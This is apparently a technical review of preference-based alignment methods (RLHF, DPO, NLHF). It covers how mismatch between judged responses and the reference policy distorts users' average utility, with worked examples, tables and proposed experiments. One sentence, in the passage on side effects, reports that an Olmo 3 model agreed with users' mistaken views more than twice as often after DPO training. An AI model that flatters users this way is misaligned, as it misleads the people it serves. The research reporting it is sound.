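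The survey by Halpern and colleagues, published in June 2026, does not decide between the two explanations. It gives the 2025 bounds for RLHF without a KL penalty, a loss between order β and order β². It presents NLHF as optimal both with and without a penalty. Its main text mentions neither the exponential lower bound nor the argument that mismatch causes it, so a reader would infer a much smaller gap between RLHF and NLHF than the 2025 paper reports.

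Halpern and colleagues assume the matched case at one point in their survey, where they describe a policy trained under a KL penalty as raising responses in order of their Borda scores weighted by the reference policy. This holds in general only if the comparisons come from the reference policy. They also warn that a weak penalty can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in probability, and this is how the exponential loss occurs.

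### Preference collapse, a separate charge against RLHF

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao et al., 2024) argues that KL-regularised RLHF gives majority preferences too much weight even when the reward model is perfect. If this is right, better preference data cannot solve the problem.

Suppose x wins 70% of its comparisons with y, and the reward model reproduces this exactly by scoring x 0.85 higher. If π_ref gives each response half the time and λ is 1, the trained policy gives x 70% of the time, matching the comparisons. If λ is 0.1, it gives x 99.98% of the time, and y almost disappears despite winning 30% of comparisons. A lopsided reference policy can also distort the result. If π_ref already gives x 90% of the time, training with a λ of 1 raises this to 95%, well above the 70% of comparisons that x wins. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme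 case preference collapse, and propose a different penalty that makes the policy's probabilities match how often each response is chosen.

Collapse can raise average utility, which is the standard that distortion uses. If 70% of users get a utility of 1 from x and 0 from y, and the rest get the reverse, always giving x produces an average of 0.70, while giving x 70% of the time produces only 0.58. The objection to collapse is about representation, because a minority almost never gets the answer it prefers. Switching to NLHF would not fix this, because without a KL limit NLHF also gives everyone x.

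Later work mostly treats the concern as a problem of diversity. Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira cite studies in which strong optimisation amplifies majority views and narrows the range of a model's responses. Some researchers respond by limiting how hard they optimise against the reward. Others train several reward models, for example one for each cluster of annotators. Halpern and colleagues fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the population's win rates, without first sorting people into clusters. A system can then choose among the resulting policies at random, or use the one that best fits a particular user. None of this bears on whether mismatch or the reward model causes the exponential loss, so an experiment on that question should measure diversity separately from average utility.

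### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The theorems describe worst cases. To find out which cause matters for less contrived populations, researchers would need to know users' utilities so they could calculate the average utility of any policy. They could take people's numerical ratings of a fixed set of responses, rescale the ratings to between 0 and 1, and simulate one Bradley-Terry comparison per person at several values of β.

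The mismatch has to vary while the users stay the same. If q is the distribution of responses from a stronger model, the researchers could draw the judged responses from

μ_t(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(1−t) · q(x)^t.

At t = 0 the data match π_ref, and at t = 1 they all come from the stronger model. Values in between give different degrees of mismatch, and the researchers can calculate B for each. For each value of t, they would build two versions of the data in which each response appears equally often. One version would pair responses independently, and the other would mostly pair close revisions of each other.

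The experiment would then train five systems on each dataset: RLHF without clipping, RLHF with clipping, RLHF with reweighted comparisons, DPO, and NLHF. It would also have to vary the KL strength, because the exponential loss can appear at one strength and vanish at another.

The joke population gives a first check on the code, because the theory already determines the results. With β at 10, B at 225, a KL budget of 0.70 and exact win rates, the results should be as follows.

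| Policy | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Reference policy, before training | 0.050 |
| RLHF or DPO without clipping | 0.0005 |
| RLHF with rewards clipped to within 2 of c's reward | 0.053 |
| RLHF with matched or reweighted comparisons | 0.100 |
| NLHF | 0.100 |
| Best permitted policy | 0.100 |

Clipping prevents the disaster here but recovers only about half of the achievable utility. A fair comparison also has to use the same benchmark for every method. If the developer fixed λ at 0.035 instead of fixing the budget, clipped RLHF would stay at π_ref. Comparing it only with policies at the same distance from π_ref would then mean comparing π_ref with itself, which would hide the lost utility.

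With people's ratings in place of the invented jokes, the outcome is open. The two explanations predict different patterns.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| RLHF keeps up with NLHF when B is small and falls behind as B grows, and reweighting closes the gap | Blaming the mismatch |
| RLHF stays well behind NLHF even with matched, independent pairs | Blaming the single reward model |
| RLHF falls behind when pairs are dependent, although B is small | Blaming data collection, but not the mismatch that B measures |
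| Clipping removes most of the loss while B stays large | Treating the reward gaps as the main problem |
| All five systems do about equally well at every B | Regarding the bad populations as rare |

How the loss grows with β would be as informative as its size. With B fixed, a bound of order βB allows the loss to grow at most roughly in proportion to β. Exponential growth in clipped RLHF at a fixed B would therefore contradict the 2026 result if the KL strength and clipping range met its conditions. The same growth in unclipped RLHF would not contradict it, but would show that developers cannot rely on a moderate B alone.

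The researchers should run everything twice, once with exact win rates and once with neural networks trained on a limited number of comparisons. Exact win rates isolate the effect the theorems describe. If NLHF and reweighting both worked with exact win rates but failed with trained networks, while newly collected matched data still helped, developers would have a practical reason to fix the data first, even if NLHF has the better guarantee.

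## Whether the results hold for DPO

Gölz and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF produce the same policy in their setting, so their exponential lower bound applies to both. Oko and colleagues state their more favourable result only for a version of RLHF with clipped rewards. Whether matched data would also protect the users of a DPO-trained model depends on how far the two methods are equivalent.

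### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π(x) = π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/λ) / Z, where Z is the rescaling factor. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x) = λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) + λ log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the term with Z cancels. What remains is the implicit reward of a policy, r̂(x) = λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)). DPO chooses the policy whose implicit reward makes the observed choices most probable:

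π_DPO = the policy that maximises Σ log σ(r̂(winner) − r̂(loser)), summed over all comparisons.

This is the objective for fitting a reward model, with r̂ in place of r. Apart from an added constant, each reward function corresponds to exactly one policy, so searching over policies is the same as searching over rewards. Gölz and colleagues point out that this change of variables works wherever the comparisons come from, even if they come from users who disagree. In the joke example, DPO therefore makes the same mistake as RLHF and favours the Latin joke.

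The argument requires that the policy can represent any distribution over responses at each prompt, and that every response wins at least one comparison against every other. Without those wins, the fit may have no finite solution, because the score of an undefeated response can increase without bound. Real language models and preference datasets meet neither condition.

### When the model cannot represent every policy

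A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response pairs, so changing its probability for one response also changes its probabilities for others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what DPO does under this restriction. They assume a single true reward, so the problems they find don't come from disagreement between users.

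DPO provably picks the implicit reward, among those the model can express, whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones. It measures closeness by the KL divergence for each pair of responses, weighted by how often that pair appears in the data. The weights matter only when the model can't express the true reward, in which case they determine which errors remain in the predicted win rates.

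Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

π(a₁), π(a₂), π(a₃) ∝ e^θ, e^(−θ), 1.

Raising the probability of a₁ therefore always lowers that of a₂. The true reward ranks both above a₃, which this policy cannot express. If nearly all comparisons are between a₁ and a₃, DPO matches that pair's win rate by raising the probability of a₁, which lowers the probability of the best response, a₂. The next table gives the exact outcome for λ = 1 at several pair frequencies.

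| How often a₁ meets a₃, relative to each other pair | a₁ | a₂ (best) | a₃ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| 3.65 times | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| 10 times | 47% | 21% | 32% | 1.90 |
| Almost always | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward and the same restricted policy | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

The reference policy's average reward is 2.00, so DPO makes the model worse once the pair (a₁, a₃) appears in the preference data more than about 3.65 times as often as the other pairs. In the joke example, the imbalance had to be 109 to one. RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot do worse than π_ref here, because it could leave the policy unchanged.

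This failure occurs even with unlimited data and good coverage, which π_ref provides by giving each response a third of the time. Matched data prevent it in this example. When both responses are drawn independently from the uniform π_ref, all pairs are equally common, and DPO then favours a₂, though it gains less than half as much as RLHF.

Matching also helps for a more general reason. When reward gaps are small, the logistic curve is nearly straight, so DPO on matched data amounts to a least-squares fit weighted by π_ref. With a strong KL penalty, this fit moves the parameters exactly as RLHF does in the local analysis of Gopalan and colleagues.

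The agreement no longer holds when the gaps are large. Suppose identical users with a β of 5 get utilities of 0, 0.18 and 1 from three responses. π_ref is again uniform, and the policy's probabilities for the three responses are proportional to e^θ, e^(−2θ) and 1, respectively. With matched data and λ at 0.1, DPO gives the middling response 60% of the time and cuts the best one's share from 33% to 24%. Average utility falls from 0.393 to 0.351, while RLHF with the true reward and the same restricted policy would keep it at about 0.393.

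DPO goes wrong here because the logistic curve flattens. The only reason to raise θ is that the best response is better than the middling one. That advantage narrowly outweighs the reasons to lower θ when measured in utility, but not when measured in win rates. So DPO can leave a restricted model worse than it was before training, even if all users agree and the data match perfectly.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable term to each response's implicit reward. These terms absorb the part of the true reward that the model cannot represent, so that part no longer distorts the policy. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The overall score was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This suggests that the restriction matters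 in practice, but exam questions have correct answers, so the test provides little evidence about users who disagree.

### When the reference policy disagrees with the judges

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* locates the problem in the reference policy instead. Under a KL penalty, the trained policy's log ratio for a pair is

log(π(x)/π(y)) = log(π_ref(x)/π_ref(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/λ.

If judges prefer x but π_ref generates y much more often than x, the reward gap may be too small to reverse that order. The paper claims that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if this never happens, meaning the right-hand side is positive for every pair in which judges prefer x.

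That claim is too strong for the setting Gölz and colleagues study. Suppose π_ref gives y about 20 times as often as x, a log ratio of −3, and users prefer x in 71% of comparisons, a reward gap of 0.89. With λ at 1, RLHF moves the log ratio to −2.11, so the model still gives y about eight times as often. With many comparisons of this pair, DPO also stops at −2.11, because going further would raise the loss on the 29% of comparisons where users chose y by more than it lowered the loss on the rest. Gölz and colleagues explain in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the policy gives more often.

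RLHF and DPO give different results when each pair has only one label. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the log ratio rises, so it has no minimum at any finite ratio. But a reward model that could score every response freely would also widen the gap between the two responses' scores without limit on such data. The failure comes from having too few comparisons per pair, and the disagreement with π_ref makes its effects more visible.

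Such disagreement is very common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with λ = 0.1, the paper's condition fails on 45.5% of preference pairs. The reward gap shifts the log ratio by 0.20 on average, while the reference policy's log ratios have a standard deviation of about 47. Some of that spread may come from differences in answer length, because these are log-probabilities of whole answers.

A better reference policy doesn't eliminate disagreement with the preference labels. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Even the version already trained on preferences gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs.

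*Conditional Equivalence* tests the effect of a worse reference policy by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from part of the dataset. It then trains that model on the remaining pairs, with DPO and with the paper's own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which requires a larger lead for the preferred response. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.1.

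| Share of data used to corrupt the reference policy | Pairs on which the condition fails | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO does much better in every row, but the table is weaker evidence about why. DPO's score of 25.1% from the uncorrupted model came from an older judge, so the size of its drop is uncertain. More corruption also left less data for training, and DPO's score did not fall steadily. The win rates also don't measure average utility among people who disagree.

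Researchers also call this disagreement between π_ref and the judges a mismatch, but it is separate from the mismatch between μ and π_ref. If both responses in every pair come from π_ref, B is as small as it can be, yet π_ref may still give the worse response 20 times as often as the better one. Collecting pairs from π_ref would therefore not, by itself, lower the 45%. Conversely, B can be large even when π_ref and the judges agree, if the judges mostly see bad responses that π_ref almost never gives.

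Disagreement of this kind does not necessarily count as distortion either. The benchmark policy must also stay near π_ref, so it may not be able to give the better response often. A model that still gives the worse response more often than the better one can be the best the KL limit permits.

### What DPO can learn about users who differ

Gopalan et al. and the *Conditional Equivalence* paper both assume one true reward. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al. (2025) instead divide users into types, each with its own reward function, and ask whether DPO can find the policy that maximizes users' average reward under a KL penalty.

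In general, DPO can't serve the average user, because the population's win rate would have to equal the win rate of a user with average rewards, and the curvature of the logistic function prevents this. With unlimited data, DPO's implicit rewards instead rank responses by Borda score, as fitted rewards do in RLHF, so the ranking depends on μ.

A very small change in μ can change which response DPO ranks first. In one of their examples, half the users give responses A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so B is best. If C makes up 2% of the responses shown and A and B are equally common, DPO ranks B first. If C makes up 4%, DPO ranks A first.

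Shirali and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for groups of respondents and calculated Borda scores for the answer options. Changing how often each option appears as an alternative could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136, so most questions were stable. In half of the unstable cases, moving less than 23% of the probability away from an even distribution was enough. However, survey options are few and fixed, unlike a language model's responses.

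They also prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, which agrees with the floor that Gölz and colleagues found. Even with matched data, then, DPO cannot learn this ranking from anonymous comparisons alone, but information about the annotators can supply what is missing.

The least demanding kind of information is which pairs of labels came from the same person. A developer can use these pairs to estimate how much reward gaps vary between users, then correct DPO's predicted win rates for that variance. In a simulation with three user types and 40 possible responses, ordinary DPO favoured compromise responses that were not the best on average. The corrected version moved towards the best ones, though it remained an approximation.

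With a label from every user type on every pair, DPO can find the best policy exactly. If the types are equally common, the trick is to keep only the pairs on which all of them agree. The odds that they unanimously choose x over y are

Π σ(Δ_u) / Π σ(−Δ_u) = e^(Σ Δ_u),

where Δ_u is type u's reward for x minus its reward for y. The exponent is the number of types times the average gap, which is what the developer wants to know.

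Applied to the earlier cake recipes, this method finds the answer that RLHF and NLHF both miss. The population here consists of ten equal types, three allergic to nuts and seven in a hurry, and β is 4.6. All ten choose the long recipe about 1,560 times as often as all ten choose the short one, although the long recipe narrowly loses the ordinary vote. But all ten agree in only about one set of ten labels in 6,700, and the developer has to discard the rest.

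Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for more than three types. Any loss that yields the best policy and depends on the responses only through π and π_ref must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the data with the result and then run DPO. This uses all the data but requires the reward models that DPO was meant to avoid.

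They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a set of chatbot responses relabelled by three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. They measured how often the learned ranking of two responses matched the ranking by true average reward.

| Labels | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One label from a random, anonymous type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| A label on which all three types agreed | 93.9% | 71.7% |

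Agreed labels improved both methods by 4.3 points but required repeated sampling until the types agreed. The gap between the DPO and reward-fitting columns is five times as large, so here the choice of method mattered much more than the information about users. If the two methods were equivalent in practice, there would be no gap. However, the simulated users cared only about length, and the size of the gap may be different for users with other preferences.

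### Matched data and clipping in DPO

In the idealised setting, matched data help DPO as much as they help RLHF without clipping. With these data, DPO favours the pun in the joke example, as RLHF does. But the βB bound is for RLHF with clipped rewards, and DPO has no clipping step, so the equivalence between DPO and unclipped RLHF does not extend the bound to DPO.

A developer could clip the reward after DPO training. In the idealised setting, DPO's implicit reward is the fitted reward apart from a constant, so clipping it and rebuilding the policy from π_ref would give exactly the policy that clipped RLHF gives. But a language model has too many possible responses for the developer to rebuild its probabilities this way, so they would have to train a new policy against the clipped implicit reward. That is the reinforcement learning step DPO was designed to remove.

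It would be easier to cap the implicit reward during training by limiting how far the log ratio between π and π_ref can move. Suppose the cap lets implicit rewards differ by at most 2. On the data dominated by c, the fit would put both the pun and the Latin joke 2 below c, which removes the Latin joke's false lead over the pun, as clipping did for RLHF. But the theorem for clipped RLHF does not cover this cap, because clipping changes rewards after they are fitted, while a cap during training can change the fit.

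Yuan and colleagues use "clipping" to mean limiting π_ref's log ratio, not the reward. Their method, HyPO, treats π_ref as neutral on any pair where it favours the rejected response, by replacing its log ratio with zero. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two chat benchmarks. But HyPO does not limit the implicit reward, and it weakens the pull towards π_ref on exactly the pairs where π_ref and the judges disagree. It is therefore not a substitute for reward clipping, and its policy is no longer the one that KL-penalised RLHF would produce.

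Matching the data is therefore a sensible precaution for DPO as developers use it, but not a guarantee. It removes the cause of the exponential loss in the known example and corrects the pair frequencies that mislead DPO in Gopalan and colleagues' example. However, it cannot make a restricted model express the right reward, and a separate reward model is the safer choice for that problem.

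## How far real preference data lie from the reference policy

In some of the best-documented preference datasets, models other than the one being trained wrote most or all of the responses, and the distribution of those responses can be very far from the reference policy.

### Who writes the responses

Olmo 3 is an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers collected 200,000 prompts for the DPO stage of the family's reasoning model. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model, wrote the rejected one. The developers counted the larger model's response as the better one without anyone comparing the two. They had found that training Olmo to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse, but contrasting those answers with poor ones improved it.

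*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another Olmo 3 dataset. It has 125,000 pairs from the same two Qwen models, 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations.

Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe, used responses from a larger pool of models. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Tülu 3's developers collected responses to 271,000 prompts from many strong models, some with 70 billion parameters. Scoring the responses with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one. The developers then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on these pairs.

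Many developers reuse public datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) tested five popular ones, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 pairs, by training both a Llama model and a Qwen model on each. The same responses cannot match two reference policies with different output distributions, so at least one of the models must have been trained on mismatched data.

Other developers sample from the model they are training. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains an agent for long research tasks, had the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, then paired the two best attempts with the two worst. This produced about 21,000 pairs after filtering. The training data for reward models often fall between these extremes. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, the responses usually come from an earlier version of the model or from a mixture of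 models.

The distortion theorems assume that the judges are users who disagree, but no crowd of users made the comparisons in the Olmo, Tülu or OffSeeker data. For the Olmo reasoning data, a formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows what DPO learns instead. If the chosen responses come from one distribution, π_w, and the rejected ones independently from another, π_l, the ideal DPO policy is

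π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · (π_w(x) / π_l(x))^(1/λ).

With the Olmo pairs, π_w is the larger Qwen model and π_l the smaller one. Training therefore favours whatever the larger model writes more often than the smaller one, and no user's utility enters the formula. The mismatch is severe, but the theorems do not cover the harm it causes.

### Why B is hard to estimate for text

The mismatch bound B has to hold for every possible response, however long and improbable, and small differences per token add up. A convenient measure of them is perplexity, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, define as e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gives a typical token a probability of one half. For an answer of m tokens, the log ratio between the two models' probabilities is therefore

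m · log(perplexity under π_ref / perplexity under the model that wrote it).

Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, and its perplexity is 2 under the model that wrote it and 2.5 under π_ref. A typical token then has a probability of 50% under the first model and 40% under π_ref. This difference is small, but it compounds over 500 tokens, so the whole answer has a probability of about 3 × 10^(−151) under the first model and about 10^(−199) under π_ref. If all the judged responses came from the first model, B is at least 112.

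The next table gives the log ratio for other lengths and differences.

| Perplexity under π_ref divided by perplexity under the writer | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 1.05 | 2.4 | 24 | 244 |
| 1.25 | 11 | 112 | 1,116 |

Values like these make the 2026 guarantee much less reassuring. Oko and colleagues describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, but an ordinary difference between two models is already extreme by their measure. With β at 4.6 and B at 112, βB is above 500 while e^β is 99, so the linear bound guarantees almost nothing at this β.

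Sampling gives a developer only a lower limit on B, since a rarer response may have a larger log ratio than any in the sample. A single unusual token can add almost 14 to the log ratio if π_ref gives it a probability of one in a million. Calculating the ratio for a response also requires the probability that its writer gave it. A developer may be unable to get this probability for a closed model, and it does not exist for text written by people.

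Much of B may also reflect wording that no user cares about. Suppose two models give the same advice, but one writes "do not" nine times in ten and the other writes "don't" nine times in ten. For an answer with 20 such choices, the log ratio can reach 20 · log 9, or about 44. If all users value the two wordings equally, with unlimited data every wording of the same advice gets the same fitted reward. RLHF then behaves as if the advice were a single response, so the difference in wording does no harm. Only differences in how often each kind of answer appears can mislead the reward model, but nobody has a list of the kinds that matter to users.

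### Averages instead of a bound

Averaging the mismatch gives less weight to extreme cases, but the average's usefulness depends on which responses it covers. KL(μ ‖ π_ref) averages the log ratio of μ to π_ref over the responses that the judges see. KL(π_ref ‖ μ) averages the log ratio of π_ref to μ over the responses that π_ref gives, so it is large when the judges rarely see the kind of response the model usually writes.

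In the three-joke example, β is 5. π_ref tells the pun and the Latin joke equally often, but it tells the stronger model's joke with a probability of only 10^(−130). Suppose the developer draws some of the judged jokes from π_ref and the rest from the stronger model, which always tells its own joke.

| Share of judged jokes from π_ref | B is at least | KL(μ ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ μ) | Reward of the pun minus reward of the Latin joke |
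|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 299 | 149 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 299 | 269 | 2.3 | 0.32 |
| 2% | 299 | 293 | 3.9 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 299 | 296 | 4.6 | −0.05 |

B is about 299 whether or not the reward model ranks the two jokes correctly. KL(μ ‖ π_ref) is hardly better as a measure of reward error, because it mainly reflects that the judges saw a joke π_ref is very unlikely to generate. KL(π_ref ‖ μ) tracks that error much more closely.

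This average also has a practical advantage for long texts. If a share s of the judged responses comes from π_ref, then μ gives every response at least s times its probability under π_ref, so KL(π_ref ‖ μ) cannot exceed log(1/s). With a share of 10 per cent, the limit is about 2.3, however long the answers are and whichever models wrote the rest. Adding some of the reference model's own responses to a public dataset therefore looks like a simple precaution.

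The example does not show what share would be safe in general. At 2%, the pun's lead is so small that a finite sample could easily reverse it. An average can also hide a few rare responses with badly wrong rewards, and training may push the model toward those responses. Oko and colleagues state their result in terms of B, and it remains open whether this average would also limit distortion.

### Experiments with the model's own responses

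*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO on a model's own responses with DPO on responses from UltraFeedback, using three starting models and training each for one or two rounds. One judge model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs to keep the preferences the same throughout. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Responses used for training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
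|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama did best with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr did best with UltraFeedback in the first round and its own responses in the second, and Phi-2 got worse after one round on its own responses. Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that a model benefits from varied responses in an early stage of training and from high-quality responses in a later stage.

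Response quality could explain much of this even if mismatch had no effect. When Pan and colleagues improved only the chosen responses, DPO's results improved consistently. Changing only the rejected responses made little difference. They also point out that DPO has no direct signal to promote a good response that is absent from the data. A weak model's own responses may match π_ref perfectly but include few worth promoting.

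There is less evidence on RLHF with a separate reward model. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found that a mismatch between the training data and the base model's original domain hurts DPO more than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF typically uses. This is plausible because PPO generates new responses from the current policy and gets a reward for each, while ordinary DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset. But PPO still depends on a reward model that the developer fitted to μ, so it would repeat the mistake in the joke example. Pan and colleagues also cite reports that relying too heavily on a model's own responses can make training unstable.

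None of these results measures average utility across users. Sun and colleagues used a single judge model, so their labels contain no disagreement between users, and the exponential loss cannot occur without such disagreement. However much or little matched data helped in their experiment, the result is not evidence about distortion.

Standard benchmarks can also miss side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users' mistaken views more than twice as often after DPO. The rate was higher after training on the Qwen pairs alone than after training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. Mismatch with π_ref may explain this difference, but the two sets also differ in how the developers chose the winner of each pair.

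### Repeated rounds, and drift during training

Some developers collect new comparisons after each round of training, using responses from the latest model. If they also make that model the new π_ref, every round starts with matched data. If π_ref remains the original model, the model producing the responses differs from it only as much as training has changed it. With rewards clipped to between −2 and 2 and λ at 1, as in the earlier example, B is at most 4, even for long answers. Responses from an unrelated model could give a B in the hundreds.

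Replacing π_ref in every round gives each round a new KL budget, so over many rounds the model can move any distance from the original. Each round's guarantee also compares the model only with policies near that round's starting point. In the cake recipe example, the short recipe narrowly wins although the long one has higher average utility, so repeated rounds with perfectly matched data would lower average utility from 0.22 towards 0.14.

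Drift of the policy during training is a different problem from mismatch between μ and π_ref. Even if the two are identical, the policy moves away from both as it learns, and the reward model may be less accurate for its new responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* shows that the error in a policy's expected reward is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data multiplied by a coverage coefficient. For a single prompt, this coefficient is

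C = √(Σ π(x)² / μ(x)).

Suppose that, in the joke example with matched data, π_ref tells the stronger model's joke once in a million times. A policy that always tells the pun then has a C of 1.4, while one that always tells the stronger model's joke has a C of 1,000. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error for the first policy is at most 0.014. The bound for the second is 10, which is uninformative because an error on this scale can't exceed 1. Unlike the false ranking that mismatch causes in the joke example, such errors can occur even if all users agree, and more data can reduce them.

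Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, which comes after DPO, has no KL penalty. The developers removed it to allow larger changes to the policy and report that this did not destabilise training or cause over-optimisation. The rewards come from automatic checks and a language model judge. Without the penalty, the exponential lower bound does not apply, but the training objective also has no term that pulls the policy back towards π_ref.

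### Near-duplicate responses

Responses sampled from a language model tend to repeat the same answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues attribute this to the model concentrating its probability on a few kinds of content and style. Developers can merge exact copies, but near-duplicates are harder to identify, and their number often depends on how they sampled and filtered the responses. In reward fitting, extra copies of a response act like a higher probability under μ, as in the proof by Gölz and colleagues, so a dataset can be badly skewed even if no single text appears often.

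If the data match π_ref, each kind of answer appears as often as π_ref gives it, counting near-duplicates. Removing the near-duplicates can create a mismatch. Suppose π_ref gives one answer 90% of the time, in many wordings, and another answer 10% of the time. If a developer keeps only one text for each answer, the judges see the rarer answer half the time, which is five times as often as π_ref gives it.

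Halpern and colleagues describe a requirement that adding a near-duplicate response should barely change the rewards of unrelated responses. This makes sense when the number of variants is due to chance in sampling. But it conflicts with matching, which deliberately gives more weight to the kinds of answer that π_ref produces most often. A developer has to decide whether the number of variants is noise or useful information about what the model tends to write.

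### Filtered and adaptively chosen pairs

Filtering a model's own responses creates much less mismatch than taking responses from another model. Suppose a developer samples eight attempts at a task and, as in *OffSeeker*, keeps the two best and the two worst. The very best and worst attempts then appear twice as often in the data as under π_ref. An attempt of median quality has a one-in-eight chance of selection, compared with one in two on average, so it appears a quarter as often. The log ratio between the data and π_ref never exceeds 1.4 in magnitude.

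The filter has a larger effect on the pairing. Every pair contains one good attempt and one bad one, so the data include no comparisons between two good attempts, even though a well-trained model will mostly have to choose between good attempts. The filter also makes the two attempts in a pair dependent, so RLHF's loss can be unbounded even when B is small.

Some methods choose pairs selectively to get more information from each label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) starts with unjudged responses from the reference model and calculates which pairs would contribute most to the final policy. It contrasts this with PILAF, which changes how the model generates responses so that each training step on the preferences goes in the same direction as a step towards the true objective. Both methods deliberately depart from independent sampling, and their efficiency gains do not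 show how users who disagree with one another would fare.

Chatbot Arena also chooses pairs adaptively, and its data contain real disagreement because ordinary users write the prompts and judge the answers. The site ranks models instead of training one, so it has no π_ref. The counterpart of μ is how often it shows each model. Gölz and colleagues interpret a model's average utility across users and their prompts as its usability. They worry that the site distorts the ranking by showing new and highly ranked models more often.

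The earlier cycle of three responses shows how this could happen. Suppose three models are equally useful on average, but majorities prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A. If A leads and the site shows it twice as often as the others, C moves into first place because it has more chances to beat A. If the site then shows C more often, B takes the lead, and showing B more often returns A to the top. A leaderboard based only on recent votes would keep changing its leader even though the models and the users' preferences stayed the same.

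Gölz and colleagues ask whether maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule would give more reliable rankings. Under either rule, showing one pair more often would make its estimated win rate more precise without giving that pair more weight in the ranking.

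## How large the loss is among real users

The coffee study by Brodkey and colleagues lets researchers measure distortion directly, because it uses people's ratings as a proxy for their utilities. It has no RLHF, DPO or Borda baseline, so its figures measure NLHF's loss and are only indirect evidence about RLHF's.

### Four coffees

The ratings come from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people scored four coffees from 1 to 5. Brodkey and colleagues used data from 3,369 respondents and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. In each run, they trained on 90% of the respondents, using one simulated comparison from each, and tested on the rest.

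In the main runs, people always picked the coffee they had rated higher and broke ties at random, which corresponds to an infinite β. The reference policy served each coffee a quarter of the time. With a KL budget of 0.5, a trained policy could serve any one coffee at most about 73% of the time.

When β is infinite, the floor L/ℓ grows without limit, so the theory guarantees nothing. Yet NLHF's distortion for the whole population was 1.005, so even without data on how strongly people preferred one coffee to another, their average utility was only about half a percent below the best available.

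There was also little to gain from training. Even for the group worst served by an equal mixture of the four coffees, the best permitted policy was only about 12% better. Adding RLHF to the study would not have tested the exponential loss either, because the training data matched the reference policy. NLHF's training data covered every pair equally often, and the reference policy served every coffee equally often.

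### Giving different groups different policies

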